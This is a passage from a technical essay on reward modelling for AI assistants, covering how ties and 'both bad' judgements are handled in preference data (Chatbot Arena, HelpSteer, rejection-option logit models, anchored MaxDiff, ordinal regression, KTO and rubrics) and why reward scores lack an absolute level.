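In a more recent paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use ties to try to stop assistants from learning to favour superficial features, such as wordiness. They take a preferred response, change a superficial feature while keeping the substance roughly the same, and label the two versions a tie. They show that such a tie affects training only through the gap between the two implicit rewards, the scores implied by the assistant's own probabilities. If the gap is already zero, training on the tie changes nothing, so an assistant that already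 treats two terrible answers to the homeowner as equally good learns nothing when a labeller marks them as tied.

### How leaderboards and datasets count ties

The best-known source of human comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the responses. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible votes: A is better, B is better, "Tie" and "Tie (both bad)". Users can therefore record that both responses failed, but only as a kind of tie. Whether that information is kept depends on how analysts process the votes.

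Many ranking methods treat a tie between two bad answers the same as a tie between two good ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes voting rules that count a tie as one win for each model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes a similar method to the Arena's creators, in which a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Outside chatbots, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists the standard ways to handle ties: give each side a full win, give each side half a win, or leave ties out.

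*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three Arena datasets using only wins, losses and draws, so any "both bad" votes must have been either counted as draws or dropped. They were probably counted as draws, because draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which counts ties and "both bad" votes separately, gives shares that add up to about 36%, though for a different period.

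Under Elo, the chess rating system that the Arena used at first, a model's rating changes after each vote by K × (result − expected result), where K sets the size of the steps and a draw counts as a result of ½. If two models with equal ratings both fail a thousand prompts in a row and every vote counts as a draw, neither rating moves, because each model's expected result is also ½. If one model starts 200 points ahead, its expected result is 0.76. With K = 10, the first draw between two bad answers then lowers its rating by 2.6 points and raises the weaker model's by 2.6.

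Tang and colleagues found that draws are weak evidence of how closely matched two models are. For each of four rating systems, ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average across datasets. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on prompts that an AI judge rated as very easy, and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, but the gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was. Two models will often both get an easy question right, so many draws are probably shared successes. If the data also record shared failures as draws, neither a draw nor its effect on the ratings can show whether both models succeeded or both failed.

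Some analysts discard ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) does so because ties don't help show which model is better. That is reasonable for working out how many votes are needed to tell two models apart, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to know whether either model was any good.

Developers prune training data in a similar way. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team kept pairs in which one response was better or significantly better than the other and discarded pairs of similar responses. Two equally useless responses therefore disappear from the data. Alibaba's Qwen2 team generated several responses and paired the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, so the least useless response in a bad batch becomes a preferred response.

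### Why policy training can do without the level

Developers have had good reason to put up with this, because in theory the missing constant makes no difference when the reward model is used only to train the assistant.

In reinforcement learning of the InstructGPT kind, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the starting model gives response y the probability π₀(y | x), the best possible assistant gives it

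π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies the top by exp(c(x)/β) and multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the assistant's behaviour stays exactly the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* contains this proof too.

The assistant has to say something, so when every response it could write is bad, the best it can do is write the least bad one. It needs only relative scores to find that response. Best-of-N also needs only relative scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for optimisation only has to put responses in the right order.

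The same formula shows how strong a preference it takes to teach an assistant to reject a list. Suppose the starting model ranks the homeowner's quotes 99% of the time and advises her to take none of them 1% of the time. With β = 1, the trained assistant will do each half the time if the rejection scores about 4.6 points higher than the ranking, since exp(4.6) is about 99. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 4.6 and 0 have the same effect as scores of 0 and −4.6.

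In practice, a badly placed zero can still make reinforcement learning's estimates noisier, because they come from a limited number of samples and the scores can swing widely between prompts. This may be one reason why developers normalise the scores. Direct preference optimisation avoids this problem because the constant cancels before training starts. Its implicit rewards have a definite zero, but that zero doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. A positive implicit reward means that training made a response more likely than it was in the starting model. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so training can't make every response to a prompt less likely, even if they are all bad.

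### Ways to recover the level

The proof assumes that every score on a prompt can shift together. A developer can prevent that by including a response whose quality she already knows. She could write a barely acceptable answer to each prompt, fix its score at zero, and have labellers compare it with the assistant's responses. In the earlier example, the better of the two good responses, at 1, would beat this reference answer 73% of the time, while the better of the two bad ones, at −1, would beat it 27% of the time. The comparisons would then distinguish the good pair from the bad pair. Frick and colleagues use a similar idea in their model of Arena votes, which includes an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero.

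The reference reply has to be about equally good on every prompt, which is hard to achieve. A stock reply such as "I can't help with that" is easy to reuse, but it is sensible for some prompts and useless for others, so beating it would mean something different each time.

A response that rejects every option on the list can also serve as a fixed point, but for judging the user's options. Labellers who prefer it to a response recommending the best roofing quote have in effect compared accepting that quote with waiting. Their preference doesn't show whether either response is well written, or whether the rejecting response gives good advice about finding another roofer.

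Sun and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to have labellers compare responses to different prompts. A labeller might decide that an answer about roof repairs serves its user worse than an answer about tax serves a different user. That comparison links the constants for the two prompts. With enough links, all the values of c(x) reduce to a single constant, and a modest number of absolute judgements could then set one acceptance threshold for all prompts. Sun and colleagues found no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, although comparing a roofing answer with a tax answer is a stranger task than comparing two roofing answers.

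Ordinary reward models may also learn something about how good responses are in absolute terms without any of this. A reward model is one network that scores every response with the same weights, so it can't simply store an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose it learns from thousands of pairs that each factual error lowers a response's score by one point. Two responses with zero and one errors would then score 0 and −1, and two responses with three and four errors would score −3 and −4. The second pair gets lower scores even though no labeller compared it with the first.

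Some reward scores probably do track quality across prompts, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't require them to. A network that added three points to every response on one prompt would have the same loss. Features that belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic or difficulty, are the most worrying. Their direct contribution is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference, so the data never correct it. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, a neural reward model comes close to the true reward up to an additive constant. But their bound is on the difference between two compared responses, so if all the comparisons are within prompts, it doesn't guarantee anything about the level from one prompt to another. A developer who wants to rely on that level has to check it against absolute ratings.

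### Where the missing level causes trouble

The constant matters when a system has an option whose value doesn't shift with the scores. For instance, a company might generate 16 answers to the homeowner's question and send her the highest-scoring one if its score is above zero, but otherwise refer her to a human adviser. If the best answer scores −1, she gets the adviser. If 3 is added to every score on that prompt, she gets the answer instead, although the reward model fits its training data exactly as well as before. The adviser is the company's alternative to sending any of the answers, just as waiting is an alternative for the homeowner. Comparisons among the 16 answers don't show whether the best one is better than asking a human.

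Filtering training data raises the same problem. A developer who wants good examples for an assistant to imitate might keep every response that scores above 0.5. If c(x) is high for roofing questions and low for tax questions, she will keep poor roofing advice and throw out good tax advice. Keeping the top response to each prompt avoids the uneven cut-off, but if the model always answers a prompt badly, the top response is bad too, and imitation training teaches the assistant to write it.

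Average scores are also an unreliable way to monitor an assistant after release, because they can rise when its answers improve or when users start asking about topics where c(x) is higher. Testing each new version against the old one on the same prompts removes that problem, but the result again doesn't show whether either version's answers are acceptable. If the new version wins 73% of the time, its score may have risen from 0 to 1 or from −2 to −1. On a scale where zero is acceptable, users in the second case are still getting bad answers.

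## Letting labellers reject every response

The most direct way to find out whether every response is bad is to let labellers say so. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller Nvidia dataset that used the "neither" label before HelpSteer3-Preference did. In both datasets, a "neither" vote counts as −100. Labellers could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

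### What happens to a "neither" vote

The guidelines reserve the label for pairs in which both responses are so bad that there is no point in naming a winner. In HelpSteer3-Preference, both should also have an overall helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. If both do what the prompt asked without a critical error, the labeller has to choose one, even if both could be much better. The HelpSteer2 guidelines give the example of a user who asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response answers 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time, so the labeller should reject both.

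This threshold is much lower than the one the homeowner needs. If two fluent responses each recommend a bad roofing quote, both follow her instruction, so a labeller would probably pick one. The guidelines also tell labellers to choose "neither" if neither response follows the instructions, and a literal-minded labeller could do so when both responses reject her whole list. But another guideline says that when a question rests on a false premise, labellers should generally prefer the response that points this out.

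Labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as which stock to buy. An assistant may often need to say that every option is bad when giving this kind of advice, but the dataset contains no judgements about how well it does so.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues sent each pair of responses to three to five labellers and removed the pair if even one of them voted "neither", so those votes don't reach the reward model. NVIDIA lists only preference scores from −3 to 3 on the dataset's public data card, so other researchers can't use the "neither" votes, which were recorded as −100.

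It is hard to tell how much data is lost this way. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) reports only that fewer than 10% of pairs ended up with fewer than three usable judgements. That figure combines "neither" votes with tasks labellers skipped because they couldn't rate them. It also leaves out some pairs that received "neither" votes, because a pair with five judgements could lose two and still have three.

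Deleting these votes makes sense for an ordinary reward model, which needs a winner and a loser. But it leaves the scores without a meaningful zero. In a standard test of paired responses, the team's best reward model scored responses at about −15 when they were equally likely to be the better or the worse of the pair. Wang and colleagues warn that a score from this model can't show on its own whether a response is good.

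### Giving rejection a score of zero

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train the reward model on rejections instead of deleting them. They borrow the idea from discrete choice models in economics, which treat buying nothing as one more item on the shelf. A labeller sees some number of responses, J, and either picks one or rejects them all. The model assumes that she values each response at its score plus some random noise, values rejection at zero plus noise of the same kind, and picks whichever comes out highest. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities take a form called the multinomial logit:

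P(picks response i) = exp(r(i)) / [1 + exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(J))]

P(rejects all) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(J))]

The 1 in each formula is exp(0), the term for rejecting every response. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves exp(r(i)), so a response's score is the logarithm of the odds that labellers choose it rather than reject every response. If labellers saw only one response and it scored zero, they would accept it half the time.

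The two pairs from the previous section had the same gap, so comparisons could not tell them apart. With rejection available, they look quite different:

| Pair | Scores | Picks the better | Picks the worse | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 and 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Bad | −1 and −2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Among labellers who pick a response, 73% still pick the better one in both cases, so the model keeps all the information in a comparison. But adding a constant to both scores now changes how often labellers reject the pair, so the data can also show how high or low the scores should be. When a labeller rejects both responses, the loss is smaller if both scores are lower, so training pushes both down, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss can only push one down by pushing the other up.

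A score of zero stands for different levels of quality on different prompts. Rho and Lee assume that labellers set a higher bar for a factual question than for a piece of creative writing, where small errors matter less. The reward model learns only how far each response is above or below this bar, without estimating the bar separately. A developer can then use a single cut-off for all prompts, which solves the problem of keeping poor roofing advice while throwing out good tax advice.

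However, the meaning of zero depends on the question labellers answer. A labeller loses nothing by rejecting both responses, whereas a company that withholds an answer may have to pay a human adviser to write one. If the company wants zero to mark where an answer becomes worth sending, it should ask labellers whether they would send the answer or pay for the adviser.

A response that tells the homeowner to reject every quote can still score above zero, because the score measures the response, not the quotes.

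### Why the share of rejections matters

In an ordinary set of comparisons, the first and second responses each win about half the time, because their order is arbitrary. There is no similar expected rate for rejections. Labellers might reject both responses in 5% of pairs or 60%, and a developer may be tempted to even out the data before training.

Suppose labellers reject 60% of pairs and pick each response 20% of the time. If the developer discards two-thirds of the rejections, the three outcomes become equally common. Discarding them triples the odds of every response against rejection, so every score rises by log 3, or about 1.1. The better response in the bad pair now scores about 0.1 instead of −1 and passes as acceptable.

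Rho and Lee give the general formula, which comes from work by economists in the 1970s. If an outcome's true share is Q and its share in the altered data is H, the score of response i moves by

log[H(i) / Q(i)] − log[H(0) / Q(0)]

where 0 stands for rejection. Deleting every rejection, as the HelpSteer teams did, is the extreme case. H(0) is then zero and the formula gives an infinite shift, because the data contain no evidence that anyone ever rejects anything. The opposite mistake, adding extra copies of rare rejections, lowers every score and makes good responses look unacceptable.

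Rho and Lee therefore advise against any rebalancing. That may be slightly too strict, because a developer who discarded the same fraction of rejections on every prompt, and recorded that fraction, could subtract the shift afterwards. But their other reason for leaving the data alone, that the rejection rate is useful in itself, is a good one. If labellers reject most pairs, the assistant needs better training examples more than a better reward model. If they rarely reject a pair, nearly everything is acceptable, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

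### False acceptance in best-of-N

Ordinary best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response even when all N are bad. Once a score of zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, a developer can add a check and return the winner only if its score is positive. Sometimes the reward model mistakenly gives an unacceptable winner a positive score, which Rho and Lee call a false acceptance.

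Generating more responses can make a false acceptance more likely. Suppose the assistant can't write an acceptable answer to a certain prompt, and the reward model mistakenly scores 5% of its bad answers above zero. The chance that at least one answer scores above zero rises from 5% with one answer to 56% with 16 (1 − 0.95¹⁶) and 81% with 32. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so if any bad answer scores above zero, it will return one that does.

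On easier prompts, a larger batch also contains more good responses, which usually beat the bad ones. Rho and Lee argue that the danger grows with N on hard prompts, those for which the assistant rarely writes anything acceptable. The danger should shrink again if N becomes large enough that good responses appear regularly.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score t or less. The best of N independent responses scores t or less with probability F(t)^N, so they choose the threshold τ that satisfies

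F(τ)^N = F(0)

This keeps the chance of at least one response passing on a hard prompt the same for N responses as for one. In the example, F(0) is 0.95. With 16 responses, F(τ) has to be 0.95^(1/16), or about 0.997, so only the top 0.3% of scores on hard prompts clear the threshold.

To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored them with the reward model. They counted a prompt as hard if a statistical test at the 1% level ruled out that 5% or more of its responses were acceptable, which meant that at most one of the 150 could score above zero.

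The weakness of this procedure is that the reward model helps choose its own calibration data. If it wrongly passes many of the responses to a prompt, that prompt won't count as hard, and those errors won't raise the threshold. A developer who can afford it should have people check at least some of the responses that pass.

The full method generates responses in batches. It might generate 16 and stop if the best one clears the threshold for 16. Otherwise, it generates another 16 and compares the best of all 32 with the higher threshold for 32. If that response also falls short, the system can return nothing and pass the user to a human.

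### A small test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on a very small language model, the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They trained it to write positive film reviews, then had it continue the opening words of negative ones. An existing sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and anything above zero counted as acceptable.

The researchers simulated a human labeller by adding random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the score of zero for rejecting both, then recording the option with the highest total. The reward model learned from 10,000 such choices.

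On the test prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with a single response to 210 with best-of-32, even though the average quality of the winning responses improved. Two rounds of 16 with the calibrated thresholds brought them down to 63. The full counts show what this cost:

| Method | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Good, accepted | Good, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold at zero | 210 | 177 | 1,539 | 74 |
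| Two rounds of 16, calibrated thresholds | 63 | 336 | 1,053 | 548 |

Rho and Lee report 1,000 test prompts, but each row adds up to 2,000, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the counts.

Best-of-32 without a threshold would have returned all 387 bad winners in the first row. Checking that the score is above zero stops 177 of them but also withholds 74 good responses, which seems a fair trade. This part of the gain comes most directly from letting labellers reject every response.

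The calibrated thresholds are much stricter. They prevent a further 147 false acceptances but withhold another 474 good responses, or about three for each bad one stopped. The share of good responses that the system accepts falls from 95% to 66%. A drop is unsurprising with thresholds of 0.599 for 16 responses and 0.748 for 32, since the highest possible true score is 1. A medical service might accept three extra referrals to avoid one bad answer, but a website that writes film reviews would not.

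Rho and Lee describe the loss of quality as negligible because the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But that average probably includes the responses the system would have withheld, since leaving them out should have raised the average. If so, the drop reflects the effect of stopping early, not the effect of turning away so many good responses.

To save time, they also tried the batches with the threshold left at zero. The average time per prompt fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but there were 225 false acceptances, about as many as with ordinary best-of-32.

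The experiment is a reasonable check that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated labellers followed the formula exactly, which human labellers may not do. Every prompt also had the same acceptance threshold, neutral sentiment, so the test doesn't show whether the reward model can learn to apply a stricter threshold to factual prompts than to fiction. Sentiment can also be judged from the text alone, but recognising that a roofing quote is too high requires knowing what roofs cost.

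A comparison with cheaper methods would also help. For example, a developer could use a few hundred human judgements to set a threshold on an ordinary reward model, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse that would be.

### Asking which is best before asking whether it is good enough

When a labeller rejects both responses, the developer doesn't learn which was worse. In the bad pair above, two-thirds of labellers would reject both, so only a third of the judgements would contain any information about which was worse. A developer trying to improve a weak assistant would lose most of her comparisons when she most needs them.

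Market researchers had the same problem with surveys that let shoppers choose "none of these". Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, recommend asking two questions. The shopper first picks the best product as though she had to buy one, then says whether she would actually buy one. For a pair of responses, the questions could be "Which is better?" and "Is the better one acceptable?"

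The first answer is an ordinary comparison, which a developer can use in existing training methods unchanged. The second is an absolute judgement of whether the better response is acceptable. If it isn't, the worse one can't be either, but if it is, the worse one could still be acceptable or unacceptable. The HelpSteer teams could have kept all their "neither" pairs this way, although labellers might still have chosen more or less at random between two useless responses.

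Brazell and colleagues also tested whether letting people choose nothing distorts their other choices. In two studies, adding or removing that option made little systematic difference to how people chose among the products. Whether people chose nothing depended more on how attractive the products were than on how hard it was to decide between them. This is some evidence that shoppers, at least, don't opt out mainly to avoid a difficult choice.

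### Anchored best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff, is a similar method for longer lists. People see four or five items at a time and mark the best and the worst. After several rounds with different sets, an analyst can estimate a score for every item. These scores are relative, so they don't show whether any of the items matters to the people who ranked them.

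Jordan Louviere, who invented best-worst scaling, suggested a follow-up question after each set: are all of these items important, none of them, or only some? Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, describes how to use the answers. The analyst adds an imaginary item, the threshold, and fixes its score at zero. Each answer then becomes a comparison with that item:

| Answer | What the analyst records |
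|---|---|
| All are important | Every item beats the threshold |
| None is important | The threshold beats every item |
| Some are, some aren't | The best item beats the threshold, and the threshold beats the worst |

The answer "none" means that the threshold wins, which has probability 1 / (1 + Σ exp(r)), where the sum is over the items. This is exactly the rejection probability in Rho and Lee's model. The other two answers add information that their model doesn't collect. For example, "all" shows that even the worst item is good enough.

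Orme tested the method on features of fast-food drive-throughs. A first group judged all 24 features, and he split them into the 12 highest-scoring and the 12 lowest-scoring. In a new survey, each person saw only one half. Ordinary best-worst scaling could not have shown which half was better, for the same reason that comparisons within each prompt can't show which prompt has the better responses.

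People who saw the better half said that all four features in a set were important 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the worse half. With the threshold in the model, the 12 better features all scored above the 12 worse ones. The new scores explained 95% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 91% for the best method in Orme's earlier tests. The extra question took about three seconds per set and added roughly 14% to the time.

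The analyst has to use all three answers. In the first version of the method, "some are, some aren't" added nothing to the data. Lattery (2010), in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, compared that version with the full coding, which uses all three answers, in a survey where people answered "some are, some aren't" 72% of the time. He checked whether the signs of each person's scores matched what that person had said. Someone who had called some features important and others unimportant, for example, should have both positive and negative scores. The signs matched for 162 of the 163 people with the full coding, but for only 50 with the first version.

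The reason is the same as with rebalancing. Many people sometimes answered "all" and otherwise answered "some". If the analyst ignores the "some" answers, the only evidence left about the threshold is that everything beats it, so every feature gets a positive score. Dropping ambiguous answers when collecting absolute judgements from labellers could move the threshold in the same way.

Lattery also tried a simpler approach, in which people saw a checklist at the end and ticked every item that was very important. The checklist took about 19 seconds for 20 items, while the follow-up question took about 4 seconds after each of 15 sets. But people were stricter with the checklist. In about one case in five, an item counted as very important in the follow-up questions but not in the checklist, while the reverse happened about one time in twenty. Lattery suspects that people who see ten items on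 a screen compare them with each other before deciding which are very important. A question that sounds absolute can therefore get a partly relative answer.

Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, checked such answers against real choices. They asked 448 people in Germany about 16 PlayStation 5 games, using either the checklist or the follow-up question. Half the participants knew that one of their survey answers might decide which game they received if they won a prize draw. For the others, the questions were hypothetical. Everyone then made a few choices that could have real consequences.

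The two kinds of question predicted these choices about equally well, but predictions were much more accurate when answers could have consequences. The survey then predicted roughly 65% of choices correctly, compared with 46–50% when answers were hypothetical. Hypothetical answers also overstated people's willingness to buy. In 22% of choices, they predicted a purchase but the person bought nothing, compared with 10% when answers could have consequences.

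Labellers are closer to the hypothetical group. A labeller who approves a response recommending the expensive roofer doesn't have to pay him, so she may accept advice that the homeowner would regret following. The sample was also inconsistent. About seven in ten of those who answered the follow-up question contradicted themselves at least once, calling a game worth buying in one set and not worth buying in another. A developer would need several judgements of the same response before trusting a score near zero.

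Orme deliberately calls his scores anchored rather than absolute. What one person calls "important" another may call "very important", and people who answer erratically also get smaller scores. Best-worst scaling became popular partly because it avoids such differences in how people use a scale, but the follow-up question brings some of them back.

Even so, the method would suit developers who already have labellers rank several responses at once. A labeller who has just ranked four responses could say whether all, some or none of them are acceptable, which would take little time compared with reading them. Sets should probably stay small, because people answer "some" more often when there are more items, and that answer doesn't settle whether the middle-ranked ones are acceptable. Lattery advises against asking the follow-up question for sets of six or more.

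### When two responses are nearly the same

Rho and Lee's formula and the coding for anchored scaling both assume that the odds between two choices don't depend on what else is available. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It fails when two of the choices are nearly the same. In the usual example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, the formula predicts that she will drive only a third of the time, although nothing she cares about has changed.

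Near-copies cause a similar error with responses. Suppose labellers accept a response 62% of the time when they see it alone, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. If they see it next to an almost identical copy, they have no new reason to accept, so they should still reject both 38% of the time. But with two responses, the formula gives a 38% chance of rejection only if each scores −0.19. A reward model trained on many such pairs would score an acceptable response as unacceptable.

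The error is log 2, or 0.69, for two perfect copies and log N for N of them. This could matter in practice, because two responses from the same assistant often say much the same thing. Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation but concede that similar responses would need a more complicated noise model. The problem could not arise in their experiment, because they simulated the noise as independent.

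The best recent evidence comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models to test whether a single score per model can predict which of two models will win. The scores predict less well when the models are closely related. When people compare near-copies, they judge them on the few details that differ, so the better model wins more often than its score implies. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that weren't ties, although their results against other models implied 60.3%.

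Across all votes between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. The multiplier was 1.26 for models of different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

These votes are only indirect evidence about rejection, because Arena users see two answers at a time and the analysis concerns models across many prompts. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which four language-model judges chose among three answers. In some sets, two of the answers came from closely related models. In others, they replaced one of these two with a similarly strong answer from an unrelated model.

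If independence held, this replacement would not change the odds between the other two answers. If the related answers were perfect copies and split their votes evenly, the log-odds of the outsider against either one would be 0.69 higher than with an unrelated answer in the set. The judges' choices, pooled over all prompts, showed a difference of 0.10. Within individual prompts, where a reward model compares responses, the average difference was 0.03 and not clearly different from zero, although two of the four judges showed an effect of about 0.12.

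The judges had no way to reject all three answers. If rejection behaves like the outsider, the same arithmetic applies, and similar responses would lower each other's scores by roughly 0.1 or less. That would matter for responses close to the threshold but not for most others. The problem could be worse for pairs of responses from the same assistant. In an older set of human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected. The effect was not clear in the training data alone, and they treat its relevance to reward models as an open question.

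Developers can reduce the risk by showing labellers responses that differ. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took the two responses to each prompt from two different models. Rho and Lee's formula also works for a single response (J = 1), so a developer could mix in some tasks where the labeller accepts or rejects one response, with no near-copy beside it to distort the score.

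## Rating each response on its own

Suppose the assistant writes four answers to the homeowner, and each recommends one of the bad quotes. A labeller who rates the answers separately from 1 to 7 might give them 2, 1, 2 and 2. If she can only give a thumbs up or down, she gives four thumbs down. If she has a rubric, a list of written criteria, all four answers fail the criterion "warns against signing any of these quotes". In each format, she can record that every answer is bad without a "neither" label.

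The formats differ in who sets the threshold for accepting a response. A labeller giving thumbs up or down applies her own threshold. When labellers give ratings, the developer sets the threshold afterwards. With a rubric, the person who writes the criteria sets most of the standard, and the developer decides which criteria a response can fail and still be accepted.

### From ratings to scores

The simplest way to train a reward model on ratings is to treat them as numbers and penalise the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but labellers may not use the scale that way.

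Ordinal regression drops that assumption. The model gives each response a score s and learns a cut-point ζ between each rating and the next. The probability that a labeller gives a rating of k or lower is

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s)

and the probability of exactly k is σ(ζₖ − s) − σ(ζₖ₋₁ − s). The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the rating the labeller actually gave. If the cut-points on a five-point scale are −3, −1, 1 and 3, two responses with scores of 0 and −2 get these probabilities:

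| Score | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The cut-points are the same for every prompt, so they determine c(x), much as the fixed score for rejection does in Rho and Lee's model. A developer who counts a 4 or 5 as acceptable can set the acceptance threshold at the cut-point between 3 and 4. A response with that score would get a 4 or 5 half the time.

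Statisticians call these cumulative link models, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) recommends them for analysing questionnaire ratings. A version with mixed effects can also estimate how strict each labeller is, which helps when one labeller gives a 5 to a response that another would give a 6.

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" measure the gap between two responses rather than rating each one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) applies ordinal regression to such labels by replacing s with the difference r(x, A) − r(x, B). The learned cut-points separate "slightly better" from "better", but c(x) cancels as in the Bradley–Terry model, so both responses may be useless even when one is labelled "much better".

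The grades are still worth collecting. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model this way and tested it on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of responses. It picked the wrong response 282 times, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a reward model that predicts the probability of a thumbs up. They can also train the assistant directly on the ratings with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

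KTO needs only a prompt, one response and a label of desirable or undesirable. Like direct preference optimisation, it uses an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the assistant in training, this reward is

r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The loss for each example is

desirable: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

undesirable: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

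Here z₀ is the reference point, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs weight the desirable and undesirable examples. Training lowers the loss by making desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

At the start, r and z₀ are both zero, so every example has a loss of half its weight. Suppose a labeller marks an answer recommending the uninsured contractor as undesirable, and training lowers its r to −10 while z₀ stays at zero. With β at its usual value of 0.1 and λ_U at 1, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. If it is 200 tokens long, lowering each token's probability by about 5% is enough to produce that change.

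If both responses to a prompt are bad, KTO can push both down, although the probability they lose has to go to other responses.

### Why the reference point is not the acceptance threshold

It would be natural to read z₀ as the quality at which a labeller switches from thumbs down to thumbs up. In fact, it measures how far the assistant has drifted from the starting model:

z₀ = KL(π(y′ | x) ‖ π₀(y′ | x))

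The value z₀ is the average implicit reward of the responses the assistant would now write. Generating new responses during training is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. The roofing question might be paired with an answer about tax. They average the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, replace a negative average with zero, and use the result for every example in the batch.

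The calculation of z₀ doesn't use the labels. If labellers became stricter, they would mark more responses undesirable, but the formula for z₀ would stay the same. A labeller's acceptance threshold affects KTO only through the labels she chooses. A response with r above z₀ may still not meet her standard, because r above z₀ means only that the response has become more likely by more than the average drift.

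The reference point, z₀, is meant to discourage crude changes to the assistant. If a change makes a good answer more likely but also shifts many unrelated answers, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Removing z₀ lowered scores by about four points on each of two reasoning benchmarks. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that developers can set z₀ to zero when the starting model has already learned to imitate the same desirable responses, which suggests that z₀ is not the labeller's standard.

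They also prove that, if z₀ is held fixed, the constant c(x) affects the human value that KTO's formula assigns to each response, so preferences alone can't determine those values.

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But the researchers made most of the labels from comparisons, marking the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable. If both answers to the homeowner were bad, the less bad one would still count as desirable. The researchers call this conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

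In one experiment, KTO was trained on only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting model beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for direct preference optimisation on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. This shows that KTO doesn't need both responses from a pair, but not how well it works when responses are rated on their own from the start, because these labels still recorded which response had won.

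### Scoring responses with rubrics

A rubric splits one judgement into several smaller ones. For the homeowner's question, it might ask whether the answer mentions the rotten boards, whether it mentions the missing insurance and whether it advises against signing. A language model usually does the marking. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of criteria that the response passes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum:

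reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

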